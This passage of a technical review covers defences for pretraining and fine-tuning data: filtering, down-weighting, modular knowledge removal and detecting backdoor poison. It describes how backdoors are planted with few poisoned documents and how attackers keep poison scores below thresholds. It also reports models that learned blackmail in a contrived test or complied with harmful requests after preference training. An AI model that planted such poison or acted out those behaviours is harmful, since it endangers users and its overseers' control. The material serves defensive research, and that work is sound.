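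There is some evidence that filtering doesn't have to make refusals harder to teach. In the medical experiments, models trained with token removal learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as models trained on unfiltered data, without refusing many more ordinary questions. Models trained with document filtering had more trouble distinguishing medical questions from ordinary ones.

Rewriting and tagging are poor choices for keeping weapons knowledge out of a model, even if they improve behaviour, because the model may still learn it. Maini and colleagues designed their rewriting to preserve facts. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker with a suitable prompt may be able to extract the harmful knowledge from a model trained with tags.

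The idea of using tags this way dates back to at least 2023, when Korbak and colleagues compared filtering, tagging and reward weighting for pretraining on text scored according to human preferences. Maini and colleagues report that, at around 100 million parameters, tagged pretraining produced less toxic models than fine-tuning did. Reward weighting usually weights each example by exp(R/β), where R is the example's reward and β is a constant. This weight can be very small but is never zero, so the model always learns a little from even the worst text.

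### Penalising harmful tokens

A developer can also go further than a weight of zero and train the model to make harmful text less likely. Coalson, Bae and colleagues, in *IF-GUIDE*, use the loss

−Σ_{harmless} log p_j + λ Σ_{harmful} log p_j,

where p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j. They set λ to 1, which amounts to a sample weight of 1 for harmless tokens and −1 for harmful ones.

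One method finds harmful tokens by estimating how much each training token increases the model's tendency to produce toxic text. It selects tokens in the top 1% of scores, along with their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the training data. The score is graded, but every selected token gets the same penalty.

For a model with one billion parameters, the highest toxicity score among 25 answers to each prompt averaged 0.585 with ordinary training, 0.375 with a toxicity filter and 0.118 with the penalty. The penalty also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 18.7 to 22.2, while the filter left it almost unchanged. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negative weight, because the filter removed whole examples flagged by a toxicity classifier, while the penalty applied to single tokens chosen by another method.

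False positives do more harm under this method than under filtering, because the model learns to avoid a harmless token instead of just missing a chance to learn it. The loss also has no lower bound. Each tenfold reduction in a token's probability lowers it by 2.3, whether the probability falls from 10% to 1% or from 0.01% to 0.001%.

Coalson and colleagues tested their method on toxicity, and it may be less suitable for dangerous knowledge, because making one description of a procedure improbable doesn't necessarily remove the facts behind it. They also calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity on toxic and harmless prompts. When they subtracted a multiple of this difference from the penalised model's activity, both measures of toxicity rose to 1.0, the maximum. They interpret this as a sign that the model had learned to suppress toxicity. If a model suppressed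 weapons knowledge in a similar way, someone with access to its weights might be able to reverse the suppression.

### Storing the knowledge in a removable module

Filtering gives everyone the same restricted model, including vaccine researchers who need the missing knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose GRAM, a method that lets a developer switch such knowledge on or off. It adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology, for example, it can use its general knowledge, but only the virology module learns from the text. The developer can delete that module before releasing the model to the public.

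AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a test on an 800-million-parameter model with four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Each subject has its own module that can be turned on or off independently, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, and the resulting model was about as resistant to relearning the subject. In a further test, the method, called GRAM, matched filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

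These results measure how well the models predict text, not whether they can carry out dangerous tasks. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in its production models. The researchers also tested a simpler alternative, in which they trained a model on filtered data and then trained a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, on the restricted subject. This also kept the restricted knowledge separate.

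GRAM uses each text's label to decide which part of the model learns from it, so the general part could learn from mislabelled virology text, and deleting the module wouldn't remove that knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that such methods could in principle tolerate imperfect labels, because the model might learn to send similar unlabelled text to the right module. Anthropic's post reports no test of GRAM with doubtful labels.

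*Gradient Routing*, the earlier work that GRAM builds on, allows a graded approach. In theory, a developer could assign any weight to the learning signal that each example sends to each part of the network. In practice, the method uses masks that either block the signal or let it through. With graded weights, a page with a 30% chance of being dangerous could send 70% of its usual signal to the general part, but that part would then still learn from the page.

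It would probably be safer to send doubtful pages entirely to the removable module. Trusted users could still use the harmless ones, so each false positive would lose less value than under filtering. Suppose the loss is 3 for keeping a dangerous page in the general part, and 0.2 for sending a harmless page to the module, compared with 1 for filtering it out. The threshold that minimizes expected loss then falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. Public users would still lose the harmless pages, so 0.2 would be too low if most of the pages' value came from public use.

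### Dropping compared with down-weighting

None of these sources compares dropping suspected dangerous documents with keeping the same documents at a low weight. A simple model shows when the low weight would be a mistake. Suppose ten of the documents in a doubtful group contain the same dangerous fact, and the developer gives the whole group a weight w between 0 and 1. Let the model's chance of learning the fact be

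1 − exp(−10w/k),

where k sets roughly how many exposures it needs. If the harmless content of the group is worth w and learning the fact costs 3, the net value is

w − 3(1 − exp(−10w/k)).

| Exposures needed (k) | Drop | Weight of 0.1 | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.00 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

If about one exposure is enough for the model to learn the fact, a weight of 0.1 loses 90% of the harmless value and still leaves a 63% chance that the model learns it. If the model needs about 100 exposures, ten copies do little damage, so the developer should keep the documents at full weight. Under these assumptions, an intermediate weight is never best for any k, because the first exposures do the most harm while the benefit grows steadily with the weight.

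An intermediate weight can be best if the harmless benefit also comes mainly from the first exposures, as in the earlier example with a logarithm. But much of the harmless science in a flagged document probably also appears in unflagged documents, so keeping the document may bring little benefit at any weight. This fits the results of O'Brien and colleagues, whose models lost no measurable ability outside biology when the filter removed over 8% of documents.

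The experiment with randomly flipped labels comes closest to testing down-weighting. Flipping some labels from "forget" to "retain" lets a random share of the medical tokens back into training, which resembles giving all of them a small weight. The filter's effectiveness fell sharply at low error rates, which suggests that even a small weight could undo much of its benefit. However, the flips also removed harmless tokens, and the largest models had only 521 million parameters.

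The relearning experiments suggest the opposite. Models with 6.9 billion parameters remained resistant to relearning the knowledge after two passes through more than 24,000 relevant documents, so a handful of exposures was not enough for them to learn the whole subject. A single fact may take far fewer exposures, and larger models may learn from fewer examples. For weapons knowledge, a developer who doesn't know how many exposures the final model will need should therefore set a low threshold on the graded score and drop doubtful documents or confine them to a removable module.

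## Down-weighting suspected poison

A developer can use a suspect document's score to reduce its weight in training instead of dropping the document. If the score is p, the simplest rule gives the document a weight of 1 − p. For documents with middling scores, this reduces the influence of poisoned ones while keeping some of the value of harmless ones. Statisticians have proved that a related method works for the simpler problem of estimating an average from data that an adversary has partly corrupted.

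### The soft filter

In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), Ilias Diakonikolas and co-authors introduced a filter that deletes suspicious points. In *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), Dong, Hopkins and Li use a soft version that lowers the weights of these points instead.

Every point starts with the same weight. In its basic form, the filter finds the direction in which the weighted data varies most. It gives each point a score τ_i, the squared distance from the weighted mean along that direction, much as spectral signatures do. Each weight then changes to

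w_i′ = w_i (1 − τ_i / τ_max),

where τ_max is the highest score. The highest-scoring point loses all of its weight, and a point with half that score loses half. The filter repeats these steps until no direction has an unusually large variance.

The proof that this helps is short. In one round, point i loses a weight of w_i τ_i / τ_max. If B is the set of bad points and G the set of good ones, the bad weight removed minus the good weight removed is

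(1 / τ_max) × (Σ_{i in B} w_i τ_i − Σ_{i in G} w_i τ_i).

Each round removes more weight from the bad points than from the good ones whenever the bad points carry more of the weighted score. If the bad points start with a share ε of the total weight, the good points can't lose more than ε over all such rounds combined.

In the five-example class used earlier to explain spectral signatures, the clean examples scored 4, 4, 1 and 1, and the poisoned one scored 36. One round removes all of the poisoned example's weight, while the four clean examples together lose 10/36, or about 0.28, of one example's weight. In the altered version, two clean examples scored 36 and the poisoned one scored 0, so the condition fails. The round then removes all the weight from those two clean examples and none from the poisoned one.

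The theory rules out that failure by assuming that the good points have limited variance in every direction, say at most 1. If the filter finds a direction with a variance of 10, the good points can contribute only about 1, so the bad points must account for most of the score.

When no direction has a large variance, any remaining bad points can't move the mean far. If a fraction ε of the points lie at distance d from the rest, they add about εd² to the variance and shift the mean by εd. If the added variance is at most 1, then d is at most 1/√ε and the shift is at most √ε. With 1% corruption, that is a tenth of a standard deviation. The full theorem has a larger constant and a term for ordinary sampling error, but the error from corruption doesn't grow with the number of dimensions.

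This guarantee matters because bad points can look normal individually but shift the average together. But it doesn't require graded weights. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes two alternatives that delete points at random. One deletes each point independently with probability τ_i / τ_max. The other picks a random threshold between 0 and τ_max and deletes every point at or above it. Both remove the same expected weight from each point as the soft filter and have similar theoretical guarantees.

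In practice, random deletion may be better than soft reweighting, which might reduce only one point's weight to zero in each round and so can take many rounds. A random threshold often removes several points at once. Dong and colleagues prove that random deletion matches their soft filter up to logarithmic factors. They used the soft version in the main text because it was simpler to present.

The guarantee also depends on how much of the data is bad. *Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (2020) proves that a variant of the filter works whenever less than half the data is corrupted. For datasets that are mostly bad, *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) rejects as too strict the requirement that each round remove more bad weight than good. It requires only that the good points lose a smaller proportion of their weight than the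 dataset as a whole. If the whole dataset loses 20%, for example, the good points may lose at most 10%.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover backdoors

A backdoor can work without noticeably changing any average. If the corrupt share ε were 0.00016%, as it was for the largest model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, √ε would be about 0.0013 standard deviations. The soft filter would meet its own standard even if it left all of that poison in place.

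The assumption about good points is also hard to check in a deep network. The filter needs a fixed set of numbers for each example, and these must not vary too much in any direction across the clean examples. But if the numbers are the internal representations of a network trained on suspect data, they depend partly on the poison. Clean web pages also differ in many ways, so the direction of greatest variance may separate code from prose instead of poisoned pages from clean ones.

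Dong and colleagues tested their scores on real data, including CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial dead pixels. They measured how well the scores ranked outliers above normal examples, with outliers making up 20% of the data. They didn't train networks on the reweighted pictures, so these experiments give no evidence about backdoors.

Applying a weight of 1 − p once is much weaker than the soft filter, which repeats its down-weighting until the variance is small. This repetition comes close to deleting many suspicious points. For example, if the scores stay fixed, a point with half the highest score keeps only 0.1% of its weight after ten rounds.

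### Weights from training losses

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) also uses graded weights, in this case to train networks on mislabelled pictures. Networks usually learn correctly labelled examples faster, so those examples have lower losses. *DivideMix* fits two bell curves to the losses of all the examples, and uses the probability w that an example belongs to the low-loss curve as the estimated probability that its label is correct.

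DivideMix uses this probability for both a binary and a graded action. If w is below a threshold, usually 0.5, it discards the label but keeps the picture, and the networks supply a new label. If w is above the threshold, it blends the existing label y with the network's prediction q:

new label = w y + (1 − w) q.

Suppose a picture is labeled "deer" and w = 0.8, but the network gives deer a probability of 0.3 and horse 0.7. The blended label is 0.86 deer and 0.14 horse, which a sharpening step then changes to about 0.97 and 0.03. Two networks calculate these probabilities for each other, so that neither simply reinforces its own mistakes.

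The blending helped most when the errors were hard to detect. In one CIFAR-10 test, Li and colleagues changed 40% of labels to those of similar classes, such as deer to horse. DivideMix's best accuracy was 93.4% with blending and 87.7% without it. When they replaced 20% of the labels at random, blending made almost no difference: accuracy was 96.1% with it and 96.0% without. This is good evidence for graded action on mislabelled pictures, although the gain came from both the weights and the use of the network's predictions.

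DivideMix could fail to down-weight backdoored examples because it treats low losses as a sign of clean data. Gao and colleagues found that pictures with a white-square trigger had lower losses than clean ones, so DivideMix would probably give their poisoned labels weights close to 1. Anti-Backdoor Learning instead treats low losses as a sign of poison. It isolates low-loss examples early in training and later trains the model to unlearn them, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).

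### Weights learned from trusted examples

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, avoid deciding in advance whether a high or low loss is suspicious. They use a small set of trusted examples and give more weight to training examples that would reduce the loss on that set. Let g_i be the gradient of example i's loss and g_v the average gradient on the trusted set. A small training step on example i reduces the trusted loss in proportion to g_i · g_v, so the weight before scaling is

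max(0, g_i · g_v).

Suppose g_v is (1, 0) and three examples have gradients of (2, 1), (0.5, −1) and (−1, 0). Their dot products with g_v are 2, 0.5 and −1. The method clips the negative value to zero and scales the results to add up to 1, which gives the examples weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. It recalculates the weights at every step, so training takes about three times as long.

Ren and colleagues designed this method for wrong labels and for datasets in which some classes are rare. A backdoor is a harder case because the trusted set doesn't contain the trigger. Once a model has learned to respond to the trigger separately, training on poisoned examples may have little effect on its loss on the trusted set. A clean-label poisoned picture may even reduce that loss, since it has the right label and resembles other pictures of its class.

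Research on learned weights has continued, though it still often studies wrong labels. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) analyzes methods like this one theoretically. Some of these methods learn a smooth function that converts an example's loss into a weight, instead of learning each weight separately.

*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses graded weights against backdoors, including negative weights for examples whose features are far from those of trusted examples. A negative weight trains the model away from the example's label. Once the model no longer predicts that label, the weight returns to zero. This limits the damage from a false positive and keeps training from lowering the label's probability indefinitely, which was a risk with the fixed penalty on harmful tokens.

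Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, try to improve the detector instead. Their defence, HARVEY, trains a reference model to learn the backdoor, which is easier to learn than the clean data, whereas other defences train one to recognise clean examples. They report that HARVEY identifies poison much more accurately and nearly eliminates the backdoor with a negligible loss of ordinary accuracy. If a detector can separate poisoned from clean examples that well, few doubtful cases remain for a graded weight to handle.

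### How much poison survives

The strongest reason to avoid partial weights is that a backdoor may need only a small, nearly fixed number of poisoned documents. When Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes models output gibberish, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the training data ranged from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. They found the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In pretraining, they tested only simple backdoors that produced gibberish or switched the model's language, and more complex behaviour might need more poisoned examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they didn't test whether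 backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 poisoned examples that all receive the same score, p. The table compares weighting each example by 1 − p with a cut at 0.5. An example with a weight of 0.4 counts as 0.4 of an example.

| Score | Left by weights of 1 − p | Left by a cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 550 | 1,000 |
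| 0.2 | 800 | 1,000 |

At a score of 0.6, the detector rates every poisoned example as more likely bad than good, but weighting still leaves the equivalent of 400 examples, more than the 250 that were enough in the experiments. At 0.45, weighting removes nearly half of the poison and the cut removes none, but the equivalent of 550 examples remains, which may still be enough for the attack. The scores would have to be above 0.75 to bring the total below 250.

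Weights offer some protection against an attacker who can keep scores just below a known threshold. If every poisoned example scores 0.49, a cut at 0.5 lets them all through, so 250 examples are enough. With weights of 1 − p, the attacker would need about 490 for the same total weight. That is nearly twice as many, but still a tiny part of a web collection.

These calculations assume that weight is equivalent to count, so that 1,000 poisoned examples at a weight of 0.4 have the same effect as 400 at full weight. Souly and colleagues didn't test this. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch (the group of examples processed in one training step), attacks needed more poisoned examples in total. They suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive training steps on poison. If so, the 1,000 down-weighted examples could do more damage than the 400, because they can appear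 in more steps.

The effect of down-weighting also depends on the training algorithm. Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. For a parameter that only poisoned examples affect, such as one tied to a rare trigger word, multiplying every gradient by 0.4 would leave the update almost unchanged. But poisoned examples with low weights could also have less effect than a smaller number of full-weight examples with the same total weight, for instance if ordinary training undoes small changes before they build up. A developer would have to test this directly.

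### Comparing the two at the same clean loss

A fair comparison should give both methods the same amount of clean data to lose. Suppose that the scores in the running example have these invented values, with the flagged examples in the first row:

| Score | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Weight of 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9,990 | 900 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 19,980 | 100 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 969,030 | 0 | 1 |

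A cut that drops the first group loses 9,990 clean examples and leaves 100 poisoned ones. The weights remove 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, which loses the equivalent of the same number of clean examples but leaves the equivalent of 270 poisoned ones, 180 from the first group and 90 from the second. The gibberish backdoor would work with 270 poisoned examples but not with 100.

By the Neyman–Pearson argument, a hard cutoff removes at least as much poison as partial weights for the same loss of clean data, provided the suspicion ranking is correct and two examples at half weight count the same as one at full weight. This is because partial weights take some of that loss from less suspicious groups, where less poison is removed with it. The main argument for graded repeat rates is that the second condition may fail, because the last part of a clean example's weight may be less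 useful than the first.

Accurate probabilities can make the weights even less useful. If the developer gave every flagged example its calibrated probability of 8.3%, each would have a weight of about 0.92, and the equivalent of about 926 of the 1,000 poisoned examples would remain. The rule 1 − p is based only on how likely an example is to be bad, not on how much harm it could do.

### Different treatment for doubtful examples

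A developer can set two thresholds instead of one, dropping the most suspicious examples, keeping the least suspicious and treating the middle group differently. The obvious treatment is human review. Suppose that losing a clean example costs 1, keeping a bad one costs 3 and reviewing an example costs 0.3. If the reviewer is always right, review is worthwhile when it costs less than both alternatives:

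3p > 0.3 and 1 − p > 0.3.

The reviewer should therefore check examples with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.7. Review is never worthwhile if the loss assigned to it exceeds 0.75, because keeping and dropping each have an expected loss of 0.75 at p = 0.25, and at any other probability one of them has a lower expected loss. As before, a fixed loss per poisoned example is only a rough guide.

Reviewing the 10,890 flagged examples at one minute each would take about 180 hours. For a collection of a billion documents with the same 1% flag rate, review would take more than 160,000 hours, so a developer would have to limit review to a small middle group or judge whole sources at once. Reviewers may also miss clean-label poison.

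Another option is to repair the examples. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes defences that use image generators to restore suspect pictures, removing possible triggers while keeping the useful content. For text, a language model could paraphrase suspect pages. Maini and colleagues did this with moderately harmful text, but not to remove backdoors. A paraphrase meant to preserve the content could also preserve the trigger, especially if the trigger is an ordinary word or name.

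DivideMix keeps a suspect example's input and discards its label, which suits poison that pairs a normal-looking picture with the wrong class. If the model hasn't yet learned the backdoor, it may relabel the picture correctly, and training on the result teaches it to ignore the trigger. If it has learned the backdoor, it will probably restore the attacker's label. Discarding the label also doesn't help when the label was correct from the start.

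In language model pretraining, the text is both the input and what the model has to predict, so there is no separate label to discard. The closest equivalent is to mask the loss on suspicious tokens. In fine-tuning, a developer could keep a doubtful question and have a trusted model write a new answer. This would remove a malicious answer, but the developer would have to make sure that the trusted model doesn't respond to the same trigger.

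### Measured effects on accuracy and attacks

Dropping suspected examples can work very well against backdoors in image classifiers, as it did when Yuan and colleagues retrained models on filtered data. The DivideMix results measure accuracy after training with wrong labels, so they can't show whether its graded labels would work as well against an attack.

Defences are also hard to compare on how much they reduce accuracy. *TARE* (2026) examined fine-pruning, a defence that removes parts of a trained network and then trains the rest on clean data. The reported loss of accuracy fell steadily to zero as the defender had more clean data, with the network, the poison and the amount of pruning held fixed. A reweighting method with a lot of clean data could therefore appear to reduce accuracy less than a filter with little, even if the weights gave no advantage.

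*TARE* recommends comparing the results with those of a twin model that was never poisoned. If the defence reduces the twin's accuracy just as much, the loss comes from the defence and not from removing the backdoor. The calculation is easy to get wrong. An earlier internal version of the paper subtracted one difference twice and reported an accuracy loss of 4.48 percentage points for the unpoisoned model instead of 2.34.

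None of the experiments described here is a controlled comparison of down-weighting and removal, for image classifiers or for language models. Such a test would use the same detector scores, poison and trusted data for every model, choose the weights and the removal threshold so that both methods lose the same amount of clean data, and measure ordinary accuracy and attack success. Until one is done, a developer who suspects a backdoor has better reason to drop doubtful examples than to train on them at reduced weight.

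## Behaviours that no single training example reveals

Dropping, down-weighting and tagging all rely on a score that tends to differ between bad and clean examples. If both groups' scores have the same distribution, no threshold or set of weights can separate them.

### Equal score distributions

Suppose a detector's scores have nothing to do with poisoning. At any threshold, it flags the same share of poisoned and clean examples, so its recall equals its false-positive rate. In the dataset of one million examples with 1,000 poisoned, it would give these results on average:

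| Share flagged | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 500 | 499,500 | 0.1% |

Precision always equals the base rate. Weights fail for the same reason. If an example with score s gets a weight of w(s), the average weight w̄ is the same for both groups, so the poisoned share of the total weight is

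1,000 w̄ / (1,000 w̄ + 999,000 w̄) = 0.1%,

whatever function w the developer chooses.

Such a filter can still reduce the number of poisoned examples. Dropping 90% of the data would leave about 100 poisoned examples, which might be too few for an attack, but it would also remove 899,100 clean ones. Dropping examples at random would work just as well, so an experiment on filtering needs a comparison with random removal.

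This limit applies to a particular score, and another score might separate the same examples well. The problem is harder when a model learns a behaviour from many examples together, none of which looks bad on its own.

### A filtering test on ordinary fine-tuning data

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee tried to remove unwanted behaviours by filtering fine-tuning data. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoint saved after pretraining and mid-training but before fine-tuning. To save compute, they trained only a LoRA adapter, on about 25,000 examples sampled from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. They then chose seven behaviours that the fine-tuned model showed more often than the checkpoint.

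Four kinds of method scored every example for its contribution to each behaviour. A language-model judge graded examples from −5 to 5. A probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations, was trained on synthetic answers to recognise the behaviour. An activation method compared how fine-tuning changed the model's activations on the example with how it changed them on prompts that bring out the behaviour. The last method, EK-FAC, used gradients to estimate each example's influence.

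Rosser and Lee first tested these methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Each method removed 6,000 examples before retraining. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the reported counts.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Misaligned answers |
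|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 49.7% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 29.2% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 32.4% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 23.6% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.00% |

Random removal behaves like the uninformative detector, while the other methods all partly separate the two groups. EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method but reduced misalignment much less, so recall alone doesn't predict the effect on the model.

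The same methods mostly failed on the real fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee removed the 10% of examples that scored highest for a behaviour, retrained the adapter and compared the result with that of random removal. They also trained separate adapters on coding problems alone.

| Behaviour | Removing the top 10% | Training only on coding problems |
|---|---|---|
| Using bold and other formatting | No better than random | Appeared, less strongly |
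| Presenting both sides | No better than random | Appeared |
| Citing ethical frameworks | No better than random, apart from one doubtful run | Appeared |
| Leaning politically liberal | No better than random | Appeared |
| Favouring the Chinese government's views | No better than random | Appeared |
| Telling users their feelings are valid | No better than random | Appeared, less strongly |
| Refusing harmful requests | Better than random | No increase |

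In the doubtful run, the probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the retrained model also resembled the original checkpoint on every other behaviour, so the fine-tuning had probably worked badly. Removing the top 25% had little effect on most behaviours.

Removing about 2,500 examples did not change how often the model said "your feelings are valid". This is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, used "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". The researchers also removed progressively more examples to test the model's habit of presenting both sides. The habit declined at about the same pace whether the judge or chance picked the examples, as one would expect if the judge's score were uninformative.

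When Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from the training data, the share of answers with bold text didn't fall either.

The judge's instructions may explain part of the failure. For the "feelings" behaviour, they were to ignore the topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. But the probe and EK-FAC, which didn't use those instructions, also failed.

### Why refusal was the exception

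Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through faint cues spread over nearly all of the data, or the checkpoint may have already learned them during mid-training as parts of one or more assistant personas. They favour the second explanation, in which coding problems teach the model to act like an assistant and the assistant's other habits come with that role.

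Some evidence supports the second account. Olmo 3's mid-training included 100 billion tokens concentrated on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. When the researchers started the checkpoint's reasoning with "Okay" and counted only usable answers, some behaviours became as common as in the fine-tuned model. Refusal didn't increase with the "Okay" opening, which suggests the model learned it in fine-tuning.

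Refusal also seems to depend on a recognisable set of examples. It came back when the researchers added the top 25% of examples for refusal, as ranked by the judge or the probe, to the coding problems. But the model also seemed to learn to validate feelings during fine-tuning, and filtering didn't remove this, so what a model learned before fine-tuning can't explain every failure of filtering.

Rosser and Lee also ran a test starting from a checkpoint saved before mid-training. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. This fits the view that mid-training had made the behaviours harder to filter out.

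Some changes in the behaviour scores, however, may reflect how well the fine-tuning worked overall, because a model that acts less like an assistant will also show fewer of an assistant's habits. The model fine-tuned with little compute gave a usable assistant's answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model and 14.5% for the checkpoint.

### Replacing answers instead of dropping them

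Attribution methods usually estimate what would happen if a developer removed a few examples. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* (2026) points out that this is the wrong thing to estimate when any large enough part of the data can cause the behaviour. Suppose any 5,000 of 25,000 examples are enough to cause it. Removing any quarter of the dataset leaves 18,750 examples, so the behaviour remains. Each example therefore appears to have no effect, even though the dataset as a whole causes the behaviour.

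The researchers therefore replaced answers instead of removing them. They fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data, using either Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers or the original Olmo answers. The model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. These traits largely disappeared when the Olmo answers were used instead.

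Using Olmo answers for a small group of prompts and Gemini answers for the rest removed each trait. For date confusion, the group was 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail it was 540 prompts where either answer involved roleplay. Dropping the same prompts had almost no effect, probably because the model still generalised from the remaining Gemini answers, whereas the replacement answers gave it a different behaviour to learn. The researchers call these results preliminary.

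### Dropping and swapping preference pairs

A developer can make a similar replacement in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. For each pair, let m measure how far training has moved the model towards the accepted answer relative to the rejected one. The loss is

−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

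Dropping a pair removes this term. Swapping the two answers changes m to −m, so at the start of training, when m = 0, the pair pushes the model just as hard in the opposite direction. This loss can't fall below zero, unlike a loss that puts negative weights on harmful tokens.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared the two actions on Olmo 2, using its 378,341 preference pairs. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model refused nearly all of the harmful requests they tested. After DPO, it complied 7.63% of the time when the request came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Nobody had planted this behaviour. GPT-4o had chosen the accepted answers by grading responses from a pool of 20 models, and in some pairs it had rated a harmful answer above a refusal.

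To find the responsible pairs, the researchers used 150 prompts on which DPO had changed a refusal into a harmful answer. They subtracted the model's average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and averaged the differences to get a vector v. For each training pair d, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one to get v_d. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

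score(d) = (v · v_d) / (‖v‖ ‖v_d‖).

If v is (3, 4), a pair with v_d = (6, 8) scores 1, one with (4, −3) scores 0, and one with (−3, −4) scores −1. The first pair teaches the harmful behaviour and the last teaches the opposite.

The researchers then dropped or swapped the highest-ranked pairs and repeated DPO. The table shows how often the resulting models gave harmful answers. The model trained on the unmodified data did so 7.63% of the time. The gradient method is a version of LESS, which estimates the influence of training examples. The judge ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one.

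| Ranking | Drop 3,000 | Swap 3,000 | Drop 30,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 7.68% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradient | 3.75% | 6.71% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Probe | 5.13% | 6.38% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Language-model judge | 3.48% | 6.89% | 3.61% | 3.73% |

With 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, the probe gave the best results for both actions. Harmful answers fell by 63% when the pairs were dropped and by 78% when they were swapped. Ranking the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, compared with $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge.

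These results are good evidence for the ranking but weaker evidence for swapping. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the harmful rate, to 4.96%, so part of the benefit came from disturbing the preference data in general. Swapping beat dropping by 1.2 points with the probe's ranking and by 1.7 points with random selection. The results also vary between training runs. Randomly dropping 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 pairs gave rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%, a spread larger than the 1.2-point advantage of swapping over dropping with the probe's ranking.

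With only 3,000 pairs, dropping pairs did better than swapping them under every ranking. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a model needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the noise. That might explain why swapping a few pairs helps little, but not why it helps less than dropping them.

Swapping also did more damage to other abilities than dropping did. The GSM8K score was 72.5% with the original data, 72.9% after dropping the probe's top 30,000 pairs and 68.2% after swapping them. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.8% to 9.2% with dropping and to 11.2% with swapping. A developer who isn't sure the pairs are mislabelled therefore has reason to drop them rather than swap them.

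Removing whole sources reduced harmful answers further, to 1.17% with the best ranking method. Four models had supplied a disproportionate share of the highest-ranked accepted answers. According to *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire's web version of the paper, the researchers dropped every pair that included an answer from any of these four. If all 20 models had supplied equally many answers, this rule would remove about 37% of the pairs, so the result isn't directly comparable with that of dropping 8%.

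This filter's success is consistent with Rosser and Lee's results, because the filter also dealt with refusal, the one behaviour they could filter. Preference pairs may also be easier to score than ordinary fine-tuning examples, because comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels out much of what the answers share.

Even with preference pairs, developers can't always remove a behaviour after finding its cause. In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), researchers removed a planted habit of mentioning goblins. They also traced two other behaviours, inventing web links and giving flattering answers to nonsensical physics questions, to groups of preference pairs, but their interventions didn't fully remove either one.

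### Traits in unrelated data

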